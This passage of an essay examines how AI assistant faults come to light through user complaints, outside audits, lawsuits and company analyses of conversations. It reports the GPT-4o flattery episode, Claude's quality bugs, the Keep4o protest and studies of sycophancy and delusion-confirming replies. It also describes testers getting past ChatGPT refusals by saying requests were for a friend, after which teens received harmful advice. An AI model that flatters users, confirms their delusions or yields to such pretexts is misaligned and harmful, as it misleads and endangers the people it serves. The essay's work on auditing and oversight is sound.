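The website also showed students what others had already reported. Twelve said this encouraged them to look at neglected topics, but race and gender still made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. People who audit together may find more problems of the kinds they already know about and still miss other kinds.

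Someone also has to decide which reports to believe. Deng and colleagues paid 84 crowd workers to read the reports, and on average about 80% of the workers who read a report could see why its author thought the output was harmful. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most of the workers didn't. The researchers suspect these reports came from members of minorities who were underrepresented among the workers. If a community accepted only the reports that most members understood, it could throw out some of the most useful ones.

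Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry liked the reports but expected large numbers of them to be hard to analyse. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, propose using AI agents for some of this work. One agent suggests prompts, another looks for possible failures, a third drafts the report and a fourth combines the findings from many sessions. In their design, the combined findings go to the company's practitioners, so users would see them only if the company or the organisers published them.

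*WeAudit* is better suited to image generators than to private conversations. A student can report a two-word prompt without revealing anything personal, and other students can run it again. But someone who wants others to check the advice an AI gave her about her marriage has to share private details with them.

Users have compared answers without special tools. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who took a prompt that ChatGPT had praised, gave it to Claude or Gemini, and got criticism. Others pretended to be a second person to see whether ChatGPT would change its answer. This is a good test because the user changes one thing and doesn't have to show anyone the chat.

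Comparing a model with an older version from memory is less reliable. One commenter in the study remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective, but the version OpenAI released in late April 2025 was the one most notorious for flattery. The commenter may have meant an earlier version, but other users couldn't easily tell which.

### Four cases and their dates

Users compared their experiences on a much larger scale in the four cases below. The table shows when each problem began, when users complained, and when the company acknowledged and repaired it. Most of the dates come from the companies.

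| Case | Onset | First complaints | Company acknowledgement | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes too flattering | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April on X, with a full account on 2 May | New instructions late on 27 April; return to the old version from 28 April |
| Claude gives worse answers | 5 August 2025, with two more faults on 25–26 August | Early August | Full account on 17 September | In stages, 2–18 September |
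| Claude Code gets worse at programming | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | Early March | Partial explanations, then a full account on 23 April | 7, 10 and 20 April |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o | 7 August 2025 | Within hours | Within days | Back within days as an option; withdrawn again on 13 February 2026 |

### The weekend of flattery

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This behaviour clearly departed from OpenAI's published Model Spec, which already barred the assistant from flattering people.

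OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Managers chose to follow the users' ratings despite the testers' unease.

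Users' ratings probably also contributed to the problem. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional training signal, and it thinks they probably made the model more agreeable. This would be expected if flattering answers were rated only by the users they flattered.

OpenAI says it found the fault by monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" for two days. Its staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

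The effect of public posts is harder to determine. Many users had complained on social media over the weekend, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on X that Sunday that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic. So the company's leadership knew about the complaints before the repair. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. But "user feedback" could mean public posts, thumbs-down clicks or messages to the company, and OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each had. Its staff might have reached the same conclusion that Sunday even if nobody had posted anything.

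The posts probably mattered more to other users. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it proactively, so someone who noticed that ChatGPT had started praising all her ideas had no obvious way to find out why. She could learn from other people's posts that they were getting the same treatment. The posts also gave OpenAI a reason to explain itself in public, which it might not have done for a fault that only its staff had noticed.

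There are three possible explanations for why users liked the model in the test but complained about it within days of its release. The complaints may have come from different people, since only a few users took part in the test. People may also enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it after many. OpenAI leans towards this second explanation, and says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Finally, the answers may have looked worse once people could see them side by side. Someone who was pleased to hear that her business plan is brilliant might be less pleased after seeing that the model told everyone else the same thing.

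### Why Claude's users contradicted one another

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began saying that its answers had got worse. They were right, but Anthropic did not fix the problem until September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes what happened.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. On 25 and 26 August the company introduced two further faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's options. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

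Even in that hour, only 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. For two randomly chosen requests from different users, the chance that exactly one was misrouted was about 27% (2 × 0.16 × 0.84), and the chance that both were was under 3%. Two users who compared their experiences were therefore far more likely to disagree than to confirm each other's complaint.

Anthropic's system also tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server, so one person could repeatedly get faulty responses while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. On Google's cloud service, which also offered Claude, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. A programmer using that service could truthfully report that Claude was working normally.

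The initial rate happens to match the one in the earlier invented example of pooling complaints, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic doesn't say how many complaints it received, so it isn't possible to tell whether a better analysis would have caught the fault sooner.

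Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't simply read the bad answers to find out what they had in common. Users have good reason to want such controls, but the controls also mean that a company can hold all the evidence of a fault and still depend on users to point it out.

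### Programmers against a company's own tests

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a similar episode in the spring of 2026. Claude Code is a tool that writes and edits software. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of thinking it did by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen to some users. On 26 March, the company tried to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug made the tool discard its reasoning at every later turn too, so it kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the tool's code worse.

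Each change affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the instruction to keep answers short. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

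Anthropic says that users who ran the tool's feedback command, or who posted specific and reproducible examples online, ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. OpenAI said nothing as definite about users' role in the flattery episode.

Users also kept complaining after the company's first explanations. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company later said that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit and had announced them. Programmers who could read one another's complaints had less reason than a programmer on her own to accept this and conclude that they were using the tool badly.

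Pooling their experiences could show users that the tool had got worse, but not why, or whether Anthropic intended it. Many suspected that the company was short of computing power and was quietly rationing it. Anthropic denied deliberately making its models worse and described three specific mistakes, but Nolan reports that speculation continued.

Outside measurements were also largely inconclusive. The head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that the newest Claude model introduced a security flaw in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for an older one. Both could be right, because the first firm was tracking its own work and the second was comparing models on fixed tasks.

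Both Claude episodes were about quality faults, so they are only indirect evidence about contested norms. Nobody thinks that Claude should put Thai characters into English answers or forget what it is doing. Users only had to show that these things were happening. If users had complained that Claude was too cautious about medical questions, others would have said it wasn't cautious enough.

The reduction in default thinking comes closest to a dispute about a norm. Anthropic chose to trade some quality for speed, and reversed the change after users said they preferred quality. But these users were programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, usually know how to write a useful bug report, and can often share an example without revealing anything about their private lives. All of this is harder for someone who suspects that an assistant gives poor advice about grief.

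### Keep4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Within hours people were protesting on X, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The users disagreed with OpenAI's decision, partly over how warm and familiar an assistant should be.

Two studies of the protest appeared in 2026. One of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), examined 1,482 English-language posts made by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes.

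Lai also looked for what turned private grief into a public campaign. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The figure was 51.6% among posts that used the strongest words, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of them. Loss of choice had no clear link with posts about grief or friendship. Lai treats these results as associations, since people who are already angry may use both kinds of language.

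*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Users made a specific demand in 48% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse. In 46% of the posts with a demand, they wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted GPT-4o kept or restored.

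Wu used a language model to sort the posts. So far, Wu has checked its reliability only for the reasons people gave, not for their demands, using 200 posts and one human coder. Both studies also describe a very active group that is small compared with ChatGPT's user base, which had reached about 900 million people a week by April 2026. The accounts in Wu's study posted almost ten times each on average. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go would have had little reason to use the hashtag.

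### Does protest need an event?

Wu found that Keep4o posts peaked when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, and peaked higher around its final retirement in February 2026. This fits the earlier point that users can easily pool their experiences of a loss when they can name what they lost and when. They also didn't need to publish private conversations to prove that the model was gone.

Users also protested a less visible change. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model when a conversation turned to emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A user could easily mistake such a switch for an odd answer. About a fifth of the posts that made demands in Wu's study objected to this kind of interference with the model's behaviour. By then the protesters had a hashtag and knew where to find one another, so the first event may have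 made it easier for them to notice and discuss later changes.

Neither study can show that protest forms more readily around events than around individual answers, because both collected posts under a hashtag that was created in response to an event. All four cases in the table also involve a problem that began on a particular date. Users may rarely organize over gradual changes, or they may do so without a common name, which would make their complaints hard for researchers to find. To test whether sudden changes lead to protest more often, a researcher would need to compare sudden and gradual changes of similar importance and count how many of each led to a protest.

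A large protest doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025 but still retired it in February 2026, when the number of posts peaked.

Keep4o also shows how one-sided such a campaign can be. Many protesters wanted to keep GPT-4o's warmth and constant support. The same qualities may have harmed other people, who were much less likely to post about it.

### Chats that relatives found

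Some conversations have become known only after the user's death. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google that October, and her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* quoted from his chats. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, in a public ruling that lawyers in other cases can cite. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

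In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old California boy who died by suicide in April 2025 sued over his death. They had searched his phone for an explanation and found long conversations with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. In their complaint, they allege that the assistant drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies causing his death and said in its response that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

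If the parents are right about the flagged messages, OpenAI's systems detected warning signs while he was alive that his family and other users did not see. The month after the parents sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. One family's disclosure may have influenced the company's rules more than thousands of posts did, although OpenAI was also under pressure from regulators and the press.

Relatives can easily miss a person's private conversations with an AI assistant. The journalist Laura Reiley wrote in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that her daughter had confided in ChatGPT for months before dying by suicide. The family searched her journals and voice memos for clues, but learned about the chats only five months after her death, when a friend thought to check them.

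These cases can't show how often assistants cause harm or how typical the conversations were. A case becomes public only if somebody finds the chats, can open them, and is willing to publish them or go to court. Many families probably stop at one of these steps. On the other hand, people whom an assistant talked out of suicide don't appear in court records, and a lawyer chooses the passages that best support the client. The cases do show what an assistant has said to particular people, and they raise serious questions about those conversations.

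The cases in which users succeeded are also a selective sample, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about faults they had found and fixed. If users had complained about a fault that the company never confirmed, no official account would exist to prove them right. The four cases therefore make comparing experiences look more effective than it probably is.

### What a screenshot can prove

AI users who want to warn others often post a screenshot, which is weak evidence. Anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking the screenshot. A genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the user told the assistant to agree with everything. Readers usually can't see the user's stored memories or custom instructions either, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which personalisation led to different answers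 to identical prompts. A public link to the chat is harder to fake, but it may not reveal these settings.

Even an honest and complete screenshot can mislead, because it shows that an assistant can give an answer but not how often it does. If an assistant gives a bizarre answer to a certain question once in a hundred times, and a hundred people ask that question, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the bizarre answer, and that person is the most likely to post a screenshot.

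One genuine example is enough for a complaint that an assistant encouraged a child to hurt himself, just as one label was enough in the case of Google Photos. A complaint that an assistant has become more flattering, or that it treats women's questions less seriously than men's, needs many examples from people who didn't choose them for effect.

Many similar screenshots from strangers are more convincing than a single one, especially if they appear within a few days, as they did after the GPT-4o update. But once a ridiculous answer becomes popular, people try to get similar ones and post their best results, so the number of screenshots may depend as much on how funny the fault is as on how common it is.

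The company can check a screenshot against its records if its privacy rules allow staff to look. Anthropic's engineers had more freedom to examine conversations users had submitted as feedback. Pressing the feedback button therefore gives the company better evidence, though posting a screenshot lets other users compare it with their own chats. Users can do both, but most people annoyed with a chatbot probably don't do either.

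Court cases can produce stronger evidence, because the company holds the original conversations and can't easily dismiss them as forgeries. But the public may still see only part of them. In the *Raine* case, the parents quoted some passages and OpenAI submitted others under seal to give what it considered the missing context, so outsiders can't judge the whole exchange for themselves.

The examples Anthropic found most helpful in 2026 avoided most of these problems. They were specific enough for others to reproduce, so nobody had to trust the person who posted them.

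## What outsiders can learn by testing the model

A programmer who posts a reproducible example of a fault has run a small test. Outside auditors run such tests deliberately and on a larger scale, without anyone having to hand over a private conversation. An audit can stand in for real conversations only if the auditors' questions and accounts are enough like those of actual users.

### From a norm to a number

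Suppose a tester suspects that an assistant sometimes fails to tell people who want to stop taking an antidepressant to speak to a doctor first. She begins by stating the norm precisely enough that two people would usually agree on whether an answer breaks it. "Advise anyone who wants to stop an antidepressant to talk to whoever prescribed it" is probably precise enough, while "Be careful about medicines" is too vague.

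Next she writes the questions. She needs several, because an assistant may handle one wording well and another badly. If she suspects that it treats some people worse than others, she writes two versions of each question that differ in only one respect, such as whether the writer's English is fluent. If the versions differed in two respects, she couldn't tell which one had changed the answer.

She then asks each question many times, in a new conversation each time, because answers vary by chance. If the assistant leaves out the advice 1% of the time, the chance that n answers all include it is 0.99^n. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 answers give her a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If none of the 300 has the fault, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but she can't conclude that it is zero.

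Measuring how often the fault occurs takes more answers than seeing it once. If 3 of her 300 answers are faulty, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. The table shows roughly how many answers she would need for different purposes.

| What the tester wants | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 10% of answers | 29 |
| The same for a fault that occurs in 1% | 299 |
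| The same for a fault that occurs in 0.1% | 2,995 |
| To measure a 1% rate to within half a percentage point | 1,500 |
| An 80% chance of detecting that one version of a question has a 1% rate and the other 2% | 2,300 for each version |

The tester also has to grade the answers. Software can do this at low cost, but even a small error rate matters when faults are rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers are faulty and the software wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones, it will flag about 198 acceptable answers and at most 100 faulty ones. A person should therefore check the flagged answers before the tester publishes a figure.

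People also disagree about grades. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, had four psychology students mark where a chatbot told a troubled user to stop talking to it and get professional help. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some had counted any advice to see a professional, while others had looked for advice to leave the chatbot. Once the researchers defined the two kinds of advice separately, two coders agreed on advice to leave the chatbot in 95% of a sample.

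Finally, the tester reports her result with its range of uncertainty, the test dates and the model version, and publishes the questions so others can repeat the test.

### Three invented teenagers

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and talked to GPT-4o for up to two hours, following some of its suggestions. Within 25 minutes, Sophie's account had received a dangerously restrictive diet plan and advice on hiding her eating habits from her family. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

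Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. They found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed plans for it, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

The researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, a connection that lets software query a model directly. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful, or 53%. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, which makes the margin of error larger than the roughly 3 percentage points it would be if all the answers were independent. In the extreme case, where every prompt produced either 20 harmful answers or none, the 1,200 answers would be equivalent to only 60 independent ones, and the margin would be about 13 points.

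The 53% failure rate comes from prompts that the researchers wrote about dangerous subjects, so it doesn't measure how often real teenagers get harmful answers. The prompts were also sent through the API rather than from a 13-year-old's account. The three accounts are better evidence there, since they show that ChatGPT would give harmful answers to someone registered as 13. The researchers describe no matching adult accounts, so the test can't show whether the registered age made any difference.

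Repeating the test would now be harder. JCOTS notes that OpenAI uses people's behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18, and gives those it identifies as under 18 a restricted version of ChatGPT. An adult posing as a teenager on a new account might get either version.

The group used a similar method in 2026 to test whether ten chatbots would help someone plan violence. According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, the researchers collected 720 answers but tried each combination only twice. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to some prompt 30% of the time, two tries will miss it 49% of the time. The 720 answers are enough to estimate an overall rate, but two good answers don't show that a chatbot will reliably handle a given question safely.

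### A month with one invented user

Sterna and colleagues tested models over a much longer conversation. They wrote 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an invented man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. Over the month he went from odd experiences to psychotic beliefs, some about the AI itself. In late 2025 the researchers sent the same messages in the same order to 15 models, and the four students rated how far each reply recognised his condition.

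Five models had begun to describe the man's experiences in clinical terms by day 14, and another six did so between days 21 and 26. The other four never did. If the researchers had stopped after 20 messages, they couldn't have told apart the six slow models and the four that missed the problem.

A very short test could also have overrated a model. DeepSeek-V3, one of the four, mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again. The result also depended on which norm was tested. GPT-5.1 Instant reached a stable clinical view of the man by day 21 but never advised him to take a break from talking to it, so it would pass a test of recognition but fail one that checked whether it sent him elsewhere.

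Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation with each model, so they can't say how much the dates would shift in a repeat test. The script was also fixed, so the man sent the same message on day 12 whether the model's reply on day 11 had agreed with him or urged him to see a doctor. This made the 15 models comparable, but a real person might have taken the advice, or argued with it and led the model to agree with him more.

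### The same question in other people's accounts

Even a month-long test starts from an empty account. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to ask the chatbot 13 prepared questions in their own accounts and send back the answers. They also asked the same models the same questions through the API, without any memory of past users.

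The answers from people's own accounts were more varied. When asked to recommend companies, the model without memory named Tesla in 93% of its answers, compared with 35% of the answers from real accounts. Personalisation probably explains part of the gap, though an app can also differ from the API in its standing instructions and settings.

In another test, the researchers used only the API and gave GPT-4o mini pieces of other people's past conversations before each of 514 exam questions. On 23% of the questions, the model gave at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten tries without any history. Some of these answers would have appeared by chance, because another ten tries without history would also produce a few new ones. The study shows that a tester with an empty account can miss answers that other people receive. It tested exam questions and recommendations, so it doesn't show that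 personalisation makes an assistant break behaviour norms more often.

Invented user histories are an imperfect substitute for real ones. When Wang and colleagues gave the models short descriptions of made-up users, the recommendations varied even more than they did for real users. The researchers want companies to explain how personalisation works and to supply anonymised or artificial profiles that match the real mix of users.

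Real users can also notice mistakes that an invented user can't. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a personalised research tool that did well on artificial data. Its developers then interviewed 21 computer scientists, who spent about 45 minutes each checking the tool's inferences about them and correcting or disabling the wrong ones.

Paying users to ask prepared questions is a useful compromise, because their histories can affect the answers without researchers reading those histories. It works best for short surveys with harmless questions. The survey in the study of 800 users had only 13 questions because people dropped out of a longer version in the pilot. Few users would want to run a longer, more sensitive test, such as pretending for a month to lose touch with reality, in an account that remembers what they say.

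Companies can also release an update to some accounts before others. If an update has reached 5% of accounts, a tester with ten accounts has only a 40% chance that at least one has it. A model could also detect a test and behave better than usual, and repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Cha's objections to audits

Cha doubts that more realistic accounts would be enough. She argues that audits often assume that testers can specify a harm without watching real people use the system, that members of a group experience harm in the same way, and that harm doesn't change over time. She focuses on answers that one user might find thoughtful and another insulting, and leaves aside slurs and open abuse, which most people agree are harmful.

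Her objection to the first assumption has the most direct evidence, the study of 800 users. It found different answers in different accounts but didn't examine whether anyone had been harmed. Against the second assumption, she cites psychological research in which members of the same group disagreed about what counted as bias, including in cases of cultural appropriation.

Cha disputes the third by citing findings that people's circumstances and knowledge of history affect whether they see a remark as harmful. She argues that this also applies to chatbots, using the example of an imagined user who enjoys recommendations for food from her own culture and later comes to see them as stereotyping. Cha collected no new data and doesn't estimate how many harms audits miss.

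Cha thinks it would be unfair to rely on a personalised assistant to learn what each user finds harmful. People whose views differ most from the assistant's defaults would have to correct it more often than other users, and reveal more about themselves to do so.

Cha would instead let users mark an answer as harmful during the conversation and explain why if they wished. They could also see how people with similar experiences had described a harm, and adopt, reject or change that description. This would let users pool their experiences without publishing their chats, although she acknowledges that companies could ignore the reports and people could misuse them.

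Her proposal covers only harms that users recognise and feel bad about, so it would miss flattery they welcome and mistakes they don't notice. A tester who applies a fixed standard is more likely to catch both.

### What testers can do that users can't

The study of posts from r/AmITheAsshole showed that testers can measure flattery that no user has reported. Testers can also compare more products than almost any user would try. JCOTS describes a 2025 study that presented 25 chatbots with simulated teenage health crises. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots.

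Testers can publish both sides of a conversation with an invented user because there is no real user's privacy to protect. Sterna and colleagues released their scripts and the models' replies, so a sceptic can grade the replies again or send the same 30 messages to a newer model.

Outside testers can miss problems too, just as Anthropic's own tests at first missed the faults that Claude Code's users had reported. But outsiders can ask questions that a company would prefer to avoid, and different groups of testers are unlikely to miss all the same problems.

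### Who is allowed to test

The law limits what outsiders can test. The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory, tested chatbots in English and French on six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed law. It left out the seventh, child sexual abuse material, because of its legal status. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether chatbots follow one of the norms that people care about most.

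Testers may also break a company's terms of service, which commonly require accurate registration details and forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old could breach the first rule, and one who falsely says a question is for a friend could breach the second. The company can then close the account, which may end the test even if nobody goes to court.

In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the proposal along with earlier work on testers' legal risks. No general protection of this kind appears to have become US law by late 2026. The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing,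 and testing a model for flattery might not count as security research.

Recent state proposals have mostly taken approaches other than protecting outside testers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites legislation Connecticut passed in 2026 to establish independent verification of AI. Such a scheme could give approved organisations a recognised role without protecting a critic who tests a chatbot uninvited. JCOTS's options for Virginia would require companies to file risk assessments and report harmful incidents, but would not protect outside testers.

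Even a weak lawsuit can be a burden. X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which concerned data collection rather than chatbot testing, was still on appeal more than two years after X sued.

### How often people ask

A tester can measure how often an assistant fails on a question, but not how often people ask it. In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives a bad answer half the time to a question that comes up once in a million conversations, and 1% of the time to one that comes up once in a hundred. An audit would find a failure rate fifty times higher for the first question, but in 100 million conversations it would produce about 50 bad answers and the second about 10,000.

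The first fault might still be more urgent if its bad answers could kill someone. To decide, the tester would need to know how serious each fault is and how many people encounter it. She can investigate how serious a fault is by reading the answers she collected, but she can't learn how many people encounter it by querying the model.

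## Conversation records: who holds them and whether users would share them

Finding out how many people encounter a fault requires looking at real conversations, and AI companies hold nearly all of them. Outsiders see only what companies summarise, what users choose to share and what courts order companies to hand over. Each source over-represents some kinds of conversation, so a finding from one may not hold for another.

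| Record | Who chooses the conversations | Who can read them | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's aggregate analysis | The company, often by random sampling | The company's software; outsiders see totals and descriptions | The company picks the questions and decides what to publish |
| Public research dataset | People who use a research website and accept its terms | Anyone | Too much casual use and testing of models |
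| Excerpts that users post | The user | Anyone who finds the post | Striking, funny or upsetting moments |
| Donated logs | Users who volunteer, sometimes for money | The researchers they give them to | Too few people with something to hide |
| Logs disclosed in court | The judge and the parties | Lawyers and their experts; the public sees what they quote | Depends on the legal question |

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two widely used public datasets, each contain about a million conversations. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats collected. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a website where people could try different models. A critic who doubts a finding from either dataset can read the conversations.

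The people who use such websites aren't typical, though. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that WildChat had many requests for prompts to give an image generator, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what the models could and would do. People who wanted advice about personal matters, such as their marriage, probably went elsewhere.

### How a company summarises a million chats

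Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to analyse Claude conversations without having staff read them. Claude first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted help with, and is told to leave out private details. If a user asks how to make up with a friend after missing her wedding because of work, the answer might be "advice about a quarrel with a friend". Software then converts the answers into numbers that reflect their meaning and groups the ones that are close together.

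The tool drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. Finally, Claude removes any group whose description still contains something private. Anthropic's analysts can browse the descriptions from broad topics down to narrow ones and see how common each is, but they don't see what the user said about her friend.

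Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private information.

They then analysed a million conversations from people on Claude's free and Pro plans. More than 10% were about building websites and mobile apps, and writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. These figures measure what people wanted from Claude, not how well it treated them.

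The tool also found a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern nobody could have seen in a single chat. Anthropic banned the network. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is hardly a reason for a company not to look for such patterns.

### Counting flattery and distorted beliefs

Anthropic has since used the tool to study how Claude behaves. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic then used a Claude model to check whether the replies were too flattering or agreeable. The model flagged 9% of these conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

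In the r/AmITheAsshole test described earlier, AI models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figure, since the test used older models and only included writers whom readers had judged at fault. Anthropic's figure is a better estimate of how often users receive flattery, but the test is more informative about how models respond when users are in the wrong.

Anthropic invented conversations based on the relationship cases and used them to train newer models. It then gave these models the start of real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user, to see whether the newer ones would respond differently. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things changed between the two models.

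Still, Anthropic found and worked on a fault that many users probably enjoyed. It didn't have to wait for complaints, which is an advantage over a public forum. It also chose which fault to work on. Flattery was more frequent in conversations about spirituality, but Anthropic picked relationships because they produced more flattering conversations in total. The choice is defensible, and people can argue with it because Anthropic published both figures.

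In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, examining how often a conversation could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' belief that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. In another, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, and told them how long to wait before sending the next one.

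Only about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. The researchers mostly measured potential harm because they could see only one conversation at a time and rarely learned what the user did next. Some users did come back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

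Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is good evidence for the earlier concern that users don't complain about faults they like.

The rare, severe cases are harder to count accurately. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. By that standard, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be wrong only about the severe ones. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce 750 false cases in a sample of 1.5 million, where the reported rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 cases in all. The initial screening made the opposite error, discarding slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe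 signs.

*Who's in Charge?* was also a poster at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers could assess the method but presumably couldn't read the conversations either.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, each reply expressed. Anthropic then used statistics to find which values tended to appear together, and adjusted for differences in what people had asked about and how.

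Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore form different opinions of how good it is, and they would be very unlikely to compare their conversations and discover this. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately choose these differences and doesn't yet know how many of them are desirable.

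The average differences between models were small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four scales Anthropic built from the labels captured only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Some of the gap between languages could also come from the labelling, if Claude labels ordinary politeness in Arabic as warmth. Anthropic released an open dataset of the values Claude expressed and how often each appeared with an earlier study. Researchers can analyse those labels, but they can't check them against the conversations.

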